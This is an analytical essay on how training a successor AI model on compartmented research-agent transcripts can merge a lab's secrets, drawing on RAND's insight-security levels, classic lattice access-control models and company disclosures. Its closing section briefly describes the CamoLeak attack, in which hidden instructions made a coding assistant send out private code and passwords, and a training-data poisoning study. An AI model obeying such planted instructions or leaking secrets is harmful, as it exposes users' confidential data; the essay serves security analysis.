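# Training successor models on internal research transcripts and the merging of compartmented secrets

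## Compartments, research agents and their transcripts

A compartment is a named set of secrets open only to the people and systems on its authorization list. AI companies use compartments to protect algorithmic insights, which are techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as an unpublished recipe for training a model. Under the need-to-know rule, access depends on what someone's current work requires, not on rank or general trust. Companies can hand research to AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and carry out experiments over many steps. The stored record of an agent's work session is its transcript, and a company may want to train its next model on these transcripts. If it trains one model on transcripts from every compartment, that model may hold a combination of secrets that no single employee could see.

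RAND, a nonprofit American research organization, has described a similar case. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary company whose training-process team has found a recipe that reaches a given level of capability with much less computing power than competitors need. The recipe is kept in a compartment with the codeword ALPINE. Dr. Chen works on data curation in another compartment, SUMMIT, and her team has to decide which data to prioritize next. To do this, she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency varies with the mix of training data, but she doesn't need the recipe itself. A researcher cleared for ALPINE writes a sanitized summary, which reaches her through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An intruder who took over all of SUMMIT's systems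 would get the summary but nothing else from ALPINE.

We can extend RAND's scenario by supposing that both teams use research agents. The ALPINE agents open only ALPINE files and the SUMMIT agents open only SUMMIT files, so nobody breaks a rule. The company then trains a successor model (a later model or an updated version of the current one) on all the transcripts, and Dr. Chen uses it to get help with her curation code. Nobody in ALPINE approved a transfer to her and no channel logged one, but the model she is using was trained on the full recipe. Could she get the recipe by asking for it? Could part of it appear in an answer when she hadn't asked? No lab appears to have published an experiment on its own compartmented transcripts, so any answer has to rest on measurements from comparable settings and, where there are none, on inference.

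### Why labs divide their secrets

Some insights are bulky. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and a thief would have to copy it. Others fit into a few sentences, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their expert workshop pointed out that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put a price on it in March 2025: "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code." (The remark comes from a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*; Amodei was asking for government help at the time, and had reason to choose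 a large number.)

Insights also stay useful after the model they were developed for is replaced. Someone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs, can run that model at once, whereas a stolen training method can be applied to every model the thief builds afterwards. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival who had obtained this method before publication could have used it to improve each later generation of its own models. A stolen method is of little use without computing power, data and engineers, but for those who have them the gain can be large. RAND cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year.

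A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, design documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. The fallback is to divide them into compartments, which limit how much any one breach or disloyal employee can give away. At least one leading lab already works this way. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a July 2025 Financial Times report, based on unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had tightened its controls on sensitive information. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* calls the practice "information tenting" and reports that during work on the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, team members could discuss the project only with colleagues who had been given access to it.

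RAND's framework has five insight security levels (ISLs), each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the one below, from hobbyist hackers at ISL1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at ISL5. Each level includes the measures of the levels beneath it. For compartments they require the following:

- ISL1: nothing. Any employee who can log in can open any team's repository.
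- ISL2: informal need-to-know. Managers share sensitive work only with the teams that need it, and no software enforces the boundary.
- ISL3: documented compartments with codewords, authorization lists and separate nondisclosure agreements. Software enforces access and monitors what passes between compartments. The exchange between ALPINE and SUMMIT described above takes place at this level.
- ISL4: separate encryption keys for each compartment, as few shared systems as possible, and tracking in the operating system that tags any file derived from a secret one.
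- ISL5: physical separation. Staff of the most sensitive compartments work in one compartment only, and data crosses between them on controlled media under a two-person rule.

These benchmarks are estimates based on the judgment of 20 experts and a targeted literature review, and nobody has tested them against real attackers. The experts agreed strongly that insights need compartments, but disagreed about whether the higher levels justify the lost productivity and collaboration. That loss matters here because a model trained on every team's work is attractive precisely because it combines knowledge that compartments keep apart. From ISL2 upward, the framework includes a review before a company trains a model on sensitive insights, but Dr. Chen's story ends before that point.

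### What a transcript contains

Agent logs used to differ from tool to tool. The *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* is one attempt at a common standard. It comes from Harbor, a software framework that runs agents and can write ATIF logs for several of them, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Each log is a numbered series of steps, and each step has a timestamp and a source (the user, the agent or the system). An agent's step can also hold its message, its written reasoning, the tools it called with their exact inputs, and the results. The format's designers intended the logs for training as well as debugging. A later version added a field for the exact units of text the model produced, so that developers can use the logs in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

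*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, defines a step in the customary way, as one agent turn with one piece of reasoning and one action. The transcript of a single long task can pass 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), and most of that is noise to someone trying to diagnose a particular failure. A few lines could be enough for someone who wants ALPINE's recipe. The entries below are invented, but their types are ordinary.

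| Log entry | Content (invented) | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| File opened | alpine/train/schedule_v7.py | A code path: where the recipe is kept |
| Agent's reasoning | Training becomes unstable only when code makes up more than a third of the data. | A finding about the data mix |
| Command run | Start run 212 with a peak learning rate of 0.00031. | A hyperparameter, meaning a setting chosen before training starts |
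| Result | Run 212 diverged at step 9,400. | A failed experiment |
| Researcher's correction | Leave the learning rate alone and switch to the second data mix earlier, as in run 187. | A judgment that may exist nowhere else in writing |

The file path is probably the least serious of these leaks, because it shows an insider where to look but ALPINE's access controls still protect the file. The learning rate is worse, since the transcript holds a second copy of part of the recipe. RAND's list of ways to steal insights includes finding additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. Failed runs are sensitive too. RAND's coding scheme for the workshop discussions counts knowing what does not work as part of an insight, and a rival who knew about run 212 could avoid repeating it. A lab also has a reason to keep its failures, since *RSIBench-Data* (2026), a benchmark for agents that prepare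 training data, treats failed and repaired sessions as useful training material.

The researcher's correction may be the most sensitive line in the table. Much of what an experienced researcher knows never reaches a document, so an attacker who wanted it once had to recruit the researcher or get them talking. Researchers who supervise an agent type some of that knowledge into the transcript when they correct the agent's work.

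All five entries state something outright, but other know-how appears in no single entry. Suppose that ALPINE's agents run forty sessions, each with a different data mix and a different time for switching to the second mix. No transcript contains the rule that connects the first mix to the switching time, but a patient reader of all forty could work it out. People already read agent logs in this way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) used the logs from two case studies to identify five recurring causes of failure, including that the agents could not back out of failing approaches and drifted from their instructions. Diagnosing such causes requires comparing what happened at many points.

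Knowledge scattered across many transcripts can end up stated in one, because research systems condense their own history. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes agents that share records across some 10,000 machine-learning experiments. At the start of each research cycle, an agent receives the 20 best configurations so far, with their key hyperparameters, and summaries of the last ten failures. A transcript of one cycle would therefore contain results from many earlier ones. A lab that judged its transcripts one at a time could overestimate how much most of them reveal and badly underestimate a few.

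### How training changes the weights

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define weights as parameters that represent the strength of connections in a neural network, and training as the repeated adjustment of those weights on the basis of examples. For a language model the adjustment goes roughly like this. The training software shows the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that really did come next, and computes a penalty, −log p. The penalty is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows as p shrinks. The software then works out how the penalty would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient) and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

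new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

If the model gave the correct digits of the learning rate in the line about run 212 a probability of 1 percent, the penalty would be about 4.6 (using natural logarithms). At 50 percent, it would be about 0.7. One small training step may barely change the penalty, and what the model retains at the end of training depends on the rest of the data. A line in the training set therefore doesn't automatically end up in the model, but training does push the model toward reproducing it.

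When a lab trains on pooled transcripts, the software adds the penalties from ALPINE and SUMMIT and adjusts one set of weights to lower the total. This calculation does not record which compartment caused which change. A transcript about ALPINE's learning rate may change a weight, and a transcript about SUMMIT's rules for removing duplicate documents may then change the same weight again.

Labs rarely train a model from scratch. Fine-tuning trains a model further, after its main training, on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. Continual training repeats this as new data arrives, for instance with each month's transcripts. Either method can change all of the model's weights. Training an adapter instead leaves the base model fixed and changes only a small, detachable set of extra weights. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

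### Reading a file and training on it

When an ALPINE agent opens schedule_v7.py, the file's text goes into the model's prompt, the input it works from during that session. The file server can check the agent's permission first, log the access, and refuse the next request if someone has withdrawn the permission. Reading the file doesn't change the model's weights, so a new session starts without it, and an agent working for SUMMIT can run on the same model without any trace of what the ALPINE agent read. Withdrawing permission doesn't undo an earlier reading, and the transcript keeps a copy of whatever the agent opened, but the transcript is a file that the company can lock up or delete.

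Once a model is trained on that transcript, file permissions no longer control access to what it learned. The company could delete schedule_v7.py and the transcript, and close ALPINE altogether, without changing the weights in any copy of the model. Restricting the prompt does not help either, because withholding information from it does not remove knowledge from the model, as *No More, No Less* (2026) points out. Unlike a file server, which checks a name against a list, a language model has "no builtin notion of who is asking", according to *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), a study of whether such models can follow access rules.

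Logs also become less informative. The company can record what Dr. Chen asked the successor model about data mixes and what it answered, but it can't easily tell whether the answer came from public papers, from SUMMIT's own work or from ALPINE's transcripts. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) note in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that commercial software that scans outgoing text for confidential material cannot determine whether a response derives from training data the user has no right to see. They conclude that fine-tuning on several departments' documents without access control "flattens internal data silos". Theirs is a position paper, and Microsoft sells a product built on its proposals, but the gap in the logs follows from how training works.

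Instead of training a model on the material, a lab could use retrieval, in which a system fetches documents when it gets a question. The documents then stay outside the weights, where permissions still apply. Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning embeds a field's knowledge more effectively and shortens the prompts a model needs, which makes each answer cheaper. A lab that wants its next model to do research the way its best teams do has the same reasons to train on their transcripts.

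Training loses more information than reading does. An agent that opens the recipe gets every digit, while a model trained on the recipe may retain only part of it or a garbled version. How much protection that gives depends on the secret. A password is useless with one wrong character, but an algorithmic insight survives paraphrase very well, and Bhatt and colleagues stress that a model can disclose restricted content in paraphrase without having memorized its wording. If the successor model advises Dr. Chen to switch data mixes earlier whenever the share of code is high, she has learned something that ALPINE's owner might well have kept out of the summary, and the source of the advice may never be recognized.

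## How internal transcripts become training data

Before the successor model can learn from ALPINE, the company has to record the agents' sessions, gather them in one place, choose the useful ones and turn them into examples or exercises. Engineers have good reasons for each step, and no step requires anyone to ask which compartment a session came from.

### Why a lab would want its own transcripts

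Published research is mostly a record of what worked. A paper might give the final data mix but leave out the forty runs that led to it and a senior researcher's instruction to stop changing the learning rate. An agent's transcript keeps all of this, in order. To train a model to do research for days at a time, a lab needs examples of work that lasted for days, and public text contains few of them.

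The Information's 2025 article *Researchers Record Their Work So AI Can Do Their Jobs* reported that some AI researchers were recording their work in the hope that future models would learn from it. They imagined a new AI colleague reading transcripts of every meeting the organization had held and seeing every decision its staff had made at a computer. Giving one model all of this information would be nearly the opposite of need-to-know access.

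Agents now do much of the work, and they can log it automatically. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organization was getting 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent running time for every eight hours of human work. Before June, agents' total running time was below the humans'. The median member of the research organization, managers included, used more than $600 of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Running time is a loose measure of how much useful training data agents produce, since an agent monitoring a training run may write little worth learning from. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures, in which agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without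 human help but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

People still have to steer the agents. Over the six months before OpenAI's September account, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Many of those interventions were presumably corrections like the one about run 212. Several OpenAI teams saw attendance fall at their office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. People may now be taking questions they once asked a colleague in person to an agent that keeps a log.

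OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. Transcripts may therefore hold more about how to make a run work than about which research to pursue. This is uncertain because the measure leaves out what the researchers typed and what the agents read.

### Capture and the common pool

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese AI company MiniMax, describes a reinforcement learning system called Forge. Every request an agent makes for the model's next output passes through a gateway server. For each step, the system stores a state, an action and an observation. The state is everything in the model's context at that moment, including instructions, earlier conversation and tool output. The action is what the model wrote next, and the observation is what came back. If an ALPINE agent opens schedule_v7.py at step 10, the file's text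 can appear in the state for step 11 and every later step until the agent clears it from the context.

MiniMax built Forge for training runs, in which agents practice on set tasks, but a lab could log its employees' sessions in much the same way. Keeping the compartment name is easy at this point, because the logging software can identify the account and machine used for the session. Apart from ALPINE's own staff, only the people who run the logging service need read access to the record.

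Forge then sends its records to what MiniMax calls the Data Pool, a store spread over many machines. Agents add sessions to it as they finish, and the training software draws from it at its own pace, so neither has to wait for the other. In a lab that pooled its research transcripts, this would be the first place where ALPINE's sessions were stored with SUMMIT's. Each record could keep its compartment name as a field, but the field would protect the record only if the store checked it on every read.

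Meta's employees objected to this step in 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) relays an April Reuters report that the company would record its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in specific work apps and websites, with occasional screenshots. Meta wanted the program, called the Model Capability Initiative, to teach its models how people use computers, including dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. After weeks of protest, Meta told staff they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC and cited in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026).

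In June the recordings became accessible across the company. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project*, which draws on Business Insider's reporting, lists private conversations, performance-related information and transcriptions among the exposed material. Meta confirmed the incident, paused the program and said it had no indication of improper access by employees. One employee complained that the data "wasn't locked down as originally promised." The program was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the program resumed, but had not said whether it ever trained a model on the data.

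The exposure therefore involved the pooled data, not a trained model. Anyone who found the recordings could read the originals, but Meta could still lock or delete them. Meta was recording people at their computers rather than logging research agents, but a pool of agent transcripts would need the same access controls, and those controls could fail in the same way.

Origin's *How Much ‘Alpha’ Lives in Your AI Traces?* describes a small test of how much someone could learn from such a pool. Origin sells software that records AI activity on employees' computers. One of its staff took 200 sessions, containing about 4,000 prompts, from a month of the company's own AI use in summer 2026. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read the sessions without access to the web or to Origin's code and documents, and had to state the company's private working rules. A separate step then checked each statement against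 internal evidence. The test ran five times on the same sessions, and each time the model could read one more layer of them.

| What the model could read | Statements that proved true and private | Accuracy when the model called a rule private |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0 of 0 | none made |
| Also the prompts people typed | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| Also the assistant's replies | 6 of 8 | 71% |
| Also the tool calls | 7 of 9 | 78% |
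| Also process and file activity | 10 of 12 | 91% |

Five sessions of typed prompts were enough to recover three private rules correctly. In a follow-up, a second model received a description of one of these rules, which governed how Origin releases software in stages to its customers' machines. The code it wrote from that description passed all four hidden tests but missed one edge case.

The percentages are weak evidence because the counts are tiny and come from one company, which has a product to sell. GPT-5.4 also had the sessions in its prompt and did not train on them, so the results are evidence about people and models that can open the pool. The first row still matters for compartments because the model got nothing useful from metadata, and a compartment's name is metadata. Removing only the names would make the pool harder to police without making it much less revealing.

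### Selecting and converting sessions

A lab would not want to train on everything in the pool. The usual way to filter it is rejection sampling, which means scoring many attempts and keeping only those that pass. For agents that build applications, MiniMax has another agent start each finished program, press its buttons and judge its layout. If the program doesn't start, the system rejects the session immediately.

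Research is harder to score, because a well-run experiment can have a disappointing result. OpenAI already has part of what it would need to score research sessions. For its September account, it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and it sorted the tasks by how long a person would have taken. OpenAI presents this as a way to measure progress and does not mention using it for training, but a tool for choosing which sessions to train on would have to make much the same judgments.

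Keeping only the successes doesn't get rid of the failures. Suppose an ALPINE agent loses run 212 at step 9,400, takes the researcher's advice and ends the day with a stable run. The session as a whole is a success, so the failed run goes into the training set with it. The selection tool has to read sessions from every compartment, and the engineers who check its mistakes have to read at least some of them. It could carry the compartment name along in its table of scores, but a tool that looks for success has no use for the name. (A lab that wanted to filter out secrets could do so at this step.)

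The selected sessions can be used for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to produce what the agent wrote, given the context the agent had. MiniMax's examples alternate between reasoning, actions and results, so that the model learns to revise its plans as results come in. In MiniMax's reinforcement learning, each pair of state and action is a separate training sample, so a session of 300 steps becomes 300 samples. If the session's record names ALPINE only once, at the top, most of those samples will lack the name unless the software copies it to all of them.

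MiniMax also uses prompt distillation. Experts write detailed instructions for its agents, on matters such as web page design and testing, and the agents see these instructions while they work. MiniMax then deletes parts of these instructions from the training copy, so that the model learns to follow the advice without being shown it. A lab could easily do the same with research agents. If ALPINE's standing instructions named the compartment and told agents to switch data mixes early whenever the share of code was high, the training copy might omit the codeword and show agents switching early for no stated reason. The model would then learn ALPINE's rule as its default behavior.

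A lab can also turn past work into reinforcement learning tasks, each of which needs a workspace, an instruction and a way to score the result. MiniMax makes such tasks from pull requests in public GitHub repositories. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and it often comes with tests. For a bug fix, the model gets a working copy of the project and an instruction to make the repair. The attempt counts as correct if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do.

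A lab could treat ALPINE's repair of run 212 in the same way. The model would work in ALPINE's code and pass if the run stayed stable past step 9,400. The transcript itself would never enter the training set, but the model would earn a reward each time it rediscovered ALPINE's solution. Exercises like this can also lose the details that show where they came from. In MiniMax's pipeline for command-line tasks, software removes hints and file paths from the instructions to make the tasks harder. In an exercise based on ALPINE's work, the path alpine/train/schedule_v7.py would be an obvious thing to remove, and it might be the only part of the instructions that named the compartment.

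### Training and release

MiniMax trains on reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks at the same time because, according to its technical report, a model that trains only on agent tasks risks losing its general abilities, and training on one domain after another erodes earlier gains. A lab could use the same argument for mixing ALPINE's work with SUMMIT's. But two compartments of AI research are probably more alike than MiniMax's four domains, so separating them might cause smaller losses.

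The company adjusts each domain's share from one stage of training to the next, so its software must track which domain each sample belongs to when it assembles a batch. A compartment name could also remain attached at this point if the lab had kept it through every earlier step, but it would not reach the weights. The engineers who run the training can inspect the batches, as can anyone else with access to the training storage. How much of a batch the weights retain depends partly on whether the model is imitating sessions or practicing tasks.

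By the time of release, only a set of weights with a version number remains of the pool, and the compartment names survive only if someone wrote them into the model's documentation. The model was trained to help the company's researchers, so far more people may be able to question it than could ever open the pool. Labs do restrict models internally. In August 2026, OpenAI required its Astra model to run in higher-security research environments after preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI could make that decision by testing the model's capabilities. But to restrict a model because of whose secrets went into it, a lab would need a record of its training data by compartment, and that record could be lost at any of the earlier steps.

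### What companies have disclosed

Several companies have announced that they train, or plan to train, models on their own employees' work. None of these announcements confirms training on transcripts from compartmented research.

MiniMax gave the broadest confirmation when it released its M2.5 model in February 2026. It wrote that it had turned most of the company's tasks and workspaces into reinforcement learning environments, and it counted hundreds of thousands of environments in all. By then, M2.5 was completing 30 percent of the company's tasks, in departments from research and development to human resources and finance, and writing 80 percent of newly committed code. The later M2.7 diagnoses failed training runs on MiniMax's infrastructure, so its sessions could well contain algorithmic insights.

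The February post is a loosely worded product announcement. It does not specify which tasks MiniMax held back, or whether the environments came with records of how employees or agents had solved them. It does not mention compartments. MiniMax also sells access to M2.5, so anything the model learned from the company's workspaces reached customers as well as staff.

In March 2026 GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, confirmed a practice closer to training on transcripts. Over the previous year it had begun training the models behind Copilot, its coding assistant, on data from Microsoft employees' interactions, and it planned to add data from its own employees. GitHub said users accepted more of the models' suggestions in several programming languages, but it gave no figures. It did not say which Microsoft teams had contributed data or whether it had left out confidential projects.

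In the same announcement, GitHub said it would also train on individual customers' Copilot sessions unless they opted out, but not on those of business customers. It promised not to use the contents of private repositories "at rest", but code that Copilot processes during a session could go into training. A lab could likewise restrict access to ALPINE's file and still train on the copy in a transcript.

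After Meta paused its program, Elon Musk told SpaceX staff in a publicly posted video that the company's Grok model would train on "the sum total of all SpaceX information", including employees' data, Tech Brew reported. Taken literally, that would include the contents of every compartment in the company. But Musk was speaking to rally his staff, and he did not explain how SpaceX would collect or use the data. It was also unclear whether employees could opt out.

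Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, was developing a personal agent called Grok Bot for SpaceX's AI unit while SpaceX was buying Cursor. In the weeks before the product's August launch, Cursor's engineers discovered a potential problem, according to a press report, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. The headline describes an investigation, which doesn't establish that any confidential data reached SpaceX or entered a model. But if staff had to investigate where the data had gone, Cursor's records probably didn't immediately show where.

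OpenAI does not state in its September account that it trains on its agents' sessions, so the claim that it does, or soon will, is an inference from its ability and motive to do so. In that account, OpenAI classifies the agents' output by type of research work and their sessions by success. Its chart of success rates omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, so the analysis must have drawn on many people's work at once. OpenAI also has a motive, because it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Whether it keeps any compartment's sessions out of training would be a further guess.

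## Who may use a model trained on several compartments

Suppose the lab has trained its successor model on the transcripts of both ALPINE and SUMMIT. Before release, someone has to decide who gets a login. In the 1970s, researchers who worked largely on military computers settled on a rule for such cases. Dr. Chen can't have a login under that rule.

### The union of labels

A label is the set of compartments a person must have clearance for before using a document or model. ALPINE's recipe has the label {ALPINE}, and Dr. Chen's curation rules have the label {SUMMIT}. For anything that draws on both, Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplies an operator, written ⊕, that takes the labels of the inputs and gives the label of whatever a program computes from them. When labels are sets of compartments, the operator is the union of the sets:

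{ALPINE} ⊕ {SUMMIT} = {ALPINE, SUMMIT}

Information may flow into a file only if the file's label contains every compartment the information came from. In Denning's example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a mixture of medical and financial information may go only into files whose labels contain both of those compartments.

The result of a calculation gets the full union of its inputs' labels, even if it uses very little of one input. Denning's reason is consistency. Suppose a program may not copy ALPINE's learning rate into a SUMMIT file, but may write the sum of the learning rate and some SUMMIT number there. If the SUMMIT number is zero, the sum is the learning rate. The operator therefore combines labels the same way for every calculation, including training. By Denning's definition, information flows whenever one item affects the value of another, and training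 on ALPINE's transcripts affects the weights. The model gets both labels, and Dr. Chen has clearance for only one.

The Bell–LaPadula model, which came out of the MITRE Corporation in the same decade, turns labels into rules for running programs. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, reduces it to two:

- A program may read a file only if the program's label includes every compartment on the file's label.
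- A program may write to a file only if the file's label includes every compartment on the program's label.

The second rule, which restricts writing, can seem backward, and Sandhu explains it with a story. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick uses a text editor that Harry supplied, and the editor secretly copies Tom's file to a place where Harry can open it. Permissions on the original can't prevent this, because Harry never opens the original. The write rule does prevent it if Harry lacks a clearance that Tom and Dick have, because a program that can read Tom's file then can't write to any file that Harry can read. The rule applies only to software, since Bell–LaPadula assumes that people with clearance will keep secrets out of the ordinary documents they write.

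We can treat the successor model as a program with the label {ALPINE, SUMMIT}. It may read all of Dr. Chen's files, but it may not write an answer to her screen, because her session has only the SUMMIT label. Any code it writes also carries both labels, so SUMMIT's repository would need the ALPINE label as soon as someone saved that code there. Transcripts of the model's sessions would carry both labels too, and so would the next model trained on them, even if the lab had stopped using ALPINE's files by then.

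Continual training adds a difficulty that Denning noticed in files whose labels change with their contents. If the lab updates the model every month and one update includes a new compartment, everyone without clearance for that compartment loses access to the model. Dr. Chen could infer from losing access that the training data now includes transcripts from a compartment she isn't cleared for.

All of this is deliberately pessimistic. Sandhu argues that if we don't know what a program does, we have to assume that every flow that could happen does happen. A model might retain very little of ALPINE, and a lab that had measured this could argue for a smaller label, but the theory allows such arguments only as exceptions. Sandhu describes one such exception, a sanitizing process that may pass high-security information to a lower level when it cannot flow there directly. The summary that ALPINE's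 researcher wrote for Dr. Chen is an exception of this kind. The researcher could check every line of the summary before releasing it, but nobody can check a model's weights that way, so whoever approved the model's release to SUMMIT would be relying on tests of its answers.

### Ten compartments and no eligible user

If a model is trained on two compartments, the lab can probably find a few people cleared for both. As more compartments are added, the number of people cleared for all of them falls quickly. For example, a lab might have ten compartments and 90 researchers, each cleared for two, with two researchers for each of the 45 possible pairs.

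| Compartments in the training data | Researchers who may use the model |
|---|---|
| ALPINE | 18 |
| ALPINE and SUMMIT | 2 |
| Any three | 0 |
| All ten | 0 |

Labels that nobody is cleared for are not unusual in military systems. Sandhu describes one scheme with four levels of secrecy and eight projects, which allow 1,024 different labels. The scheme used 21 of them. One label at the top covered all eight projects, and no other label combined more than three. In some systems that handle the most sensitive information, no individual holds the top clearance. This is tolerable for something like an audit log, which programs write and people rarely need to read, but less so for a research model, which a lab trains for its researchers to use.

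The lab then has three options. The first is to restrict the model to a small group cleared for everything. Most of the 90 researchers the lab built the model for would be unable to use it, and the group's members would become the company's most valuable recruits for a foreign intelligence service. Each member could also reach a complete set of insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want no single insider to be able to do at ISL4, the fourth of RAND's five security levels.

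The organization can give everyone clearance for every compartment. Everyone could then use the model, but this would abolish the compartments, since each secret would have 90 authorized readers instead of 18.

Or it can release the model and accept the breach. The 90 researchers would have the same reach as if the lab had cleared them, but ALPINE's authorization list would still show 18 names. ALPINE's owner might go on approving summaries one at a time while the model answered questions from the whole company. Of the three, this is the easiest to choose by accident, because it requires nobody to sign anything. (A lab could also train the model to refuse questions outside a user's clearance. The weights would keep their label, and the secrets would be only as safe as the refusals were reliable.)

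### When a collection is more sensitive than its parts

The union rule allows anyone with both clearances to see both secrets, which is too permissive for some pairs of secrets. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalized a practice from the financial industry, where an analyst who has inside knowledge of one oil company must not advise its competitor. The paper's model groups competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class and makes what people may read depend on what they have already read. A new analyst may open any company's files, but one who has opened Oil Company A's may no longer open Oil Company B's, though Bank A's are still available.

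A second rule restricts writing. If one analyst copied Oil Company A's figures into Bank A's files, a colleague who worked for Oil Company B and Bank A could read the figures there without opening a forbidden file. A merged model would be like Bank A's files, because both analysts would have access to it.

An AI lab could put ALPINE and SUMMIT in one conflict class if the two together would let a rival rebuild its training pipeline. A researcher could then work in either compartment but never in both, so nobody could use a model trained on both. In Sandhu's version of the policy, a file that mixes two competitors' information gets the top label, and no user is ever cleared for that label.

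The policy also needs an accurate record of who has read what, which Brewer and Nash keep as a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. They argue that Bell–LaPadula can't express their policy because it lacks such a record, though Sandhu later got around this by letting a user's clearance rise with each new company the user reads about. A merged model would make the table useless, because after Dr. Chen's first question an administrator would have to either mark her as having possibly read from all ten compartments or guess which ones she had read from.

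The US government has a related doctrine called classification by compilation. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a collection of individually unclassified items if the collection reveals "an additional association or relationship". That association or relationship must meet the standard for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

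ALPINE's transcripts, for example, contain the finding that training becomes unstable when code makes up more than a third of the data. Suppose SUMMIT's transcripts contain a plan to make the next dataset 40 percent code. Neither compartment has a document saying that the company's next training run is likely to become unstable, but anyone with both facts can work it out. The order's clause doesn't literally apply, since a company's secrets aren't government information and these facts were already secret, but the same reasoning holds. A combination of facts needs at least the protection given by the union of their labels, and sometimes more.

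Some writers on classification have found the doctrine odd. One text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) raises the obvious objection that an adversary who can get the unclassified items can compile them too. This has little force in a lab, where outsiders don't have the items and the lab itself compiles them when it trains. A second text from FAS argues that officials should have classified the revealing items in the first place. To do that, our lab would have to predict which combinations matter before any model or person had seen the combined material, and ten compartments can combine in 1,013 ways.

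Storing many secrets in one model increases how much a single theft can expose, even if combining the secrets reveals nothing new. A thief who steals a model trained on ten unrelated recipes could get all ten instead of one. This risk needs a different remedy from the risk that someone will infer a new secret by combining others. If the lab removed SUMMIT's 40 percent plan from the training data, nobody could infer the coming instability from the model, but a thief would still get nearly everything else.

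### What RAND's framework requires

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a control on training models on insights, which starts at ISL2. Under this control, a lab should not train indiscriminately on highly sensitive insights if outsiders will see the model's outputs. Any use of such material needs an explicit risk review. The lab must restrict the material to models "deployed within the same security boundary" and limit outputs so that they don't meaningfully raise the risk of insights leaking beyond it.

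If that boundary surrounds the lab, Dr. Chen may use the merged model after a review. If it surrounds the compartment, the lab should never have trained the model for her.

The boundary in this control is most sensibly read as the edge of the lab at ISL2 and the edge of the compartment from ISL3 upward. A lab at ISL3 has to keep the ISL2 control while software restricts what passes between compartments. If the boundary still meant the whole lab, training would be a permitted way around every ISL3 measure. The ALPINE summary needed its owner's authorization and triggered an alert, so it would make little sense for the same lab to let the full recipe pass through training after one review. RAND doesn't spell this out, though, and a lab that wanted to merge its transcripts could cite the text in its favor. The control begins with models whose outputs are "externally exposed", the company's perimeter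 is the only boundary that software enforces at ISL2, and the framework tends to write "compartment boundaries" when it means those.

RAND's list of attack methods supports the stricter reading. One entry covers coding assistants that have trained on a company's whole codebase or can search it. Such an assistant can suggest sensitive code to people who have no access to the repository it came from, because the assistant has broader permissions than any single user. The leak may be accidental, or an attacker with access to the assistant may trigger it deliberately. Security staff at leading AI companies told RAND that this was a growing concern.

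RAND's two examples do not fully support its warning. In one, called CamoLeak, researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat send out source code and passwords from private repositories. Copilot could read those repositories during the session, so the demonstration provides little evidence about secrets in weights. In the other, researchers planted files in training data so that a code-completion model would recommend insecure settings. This shows that training material can affect later suggestions, but the researchers designed the files to have that effect.

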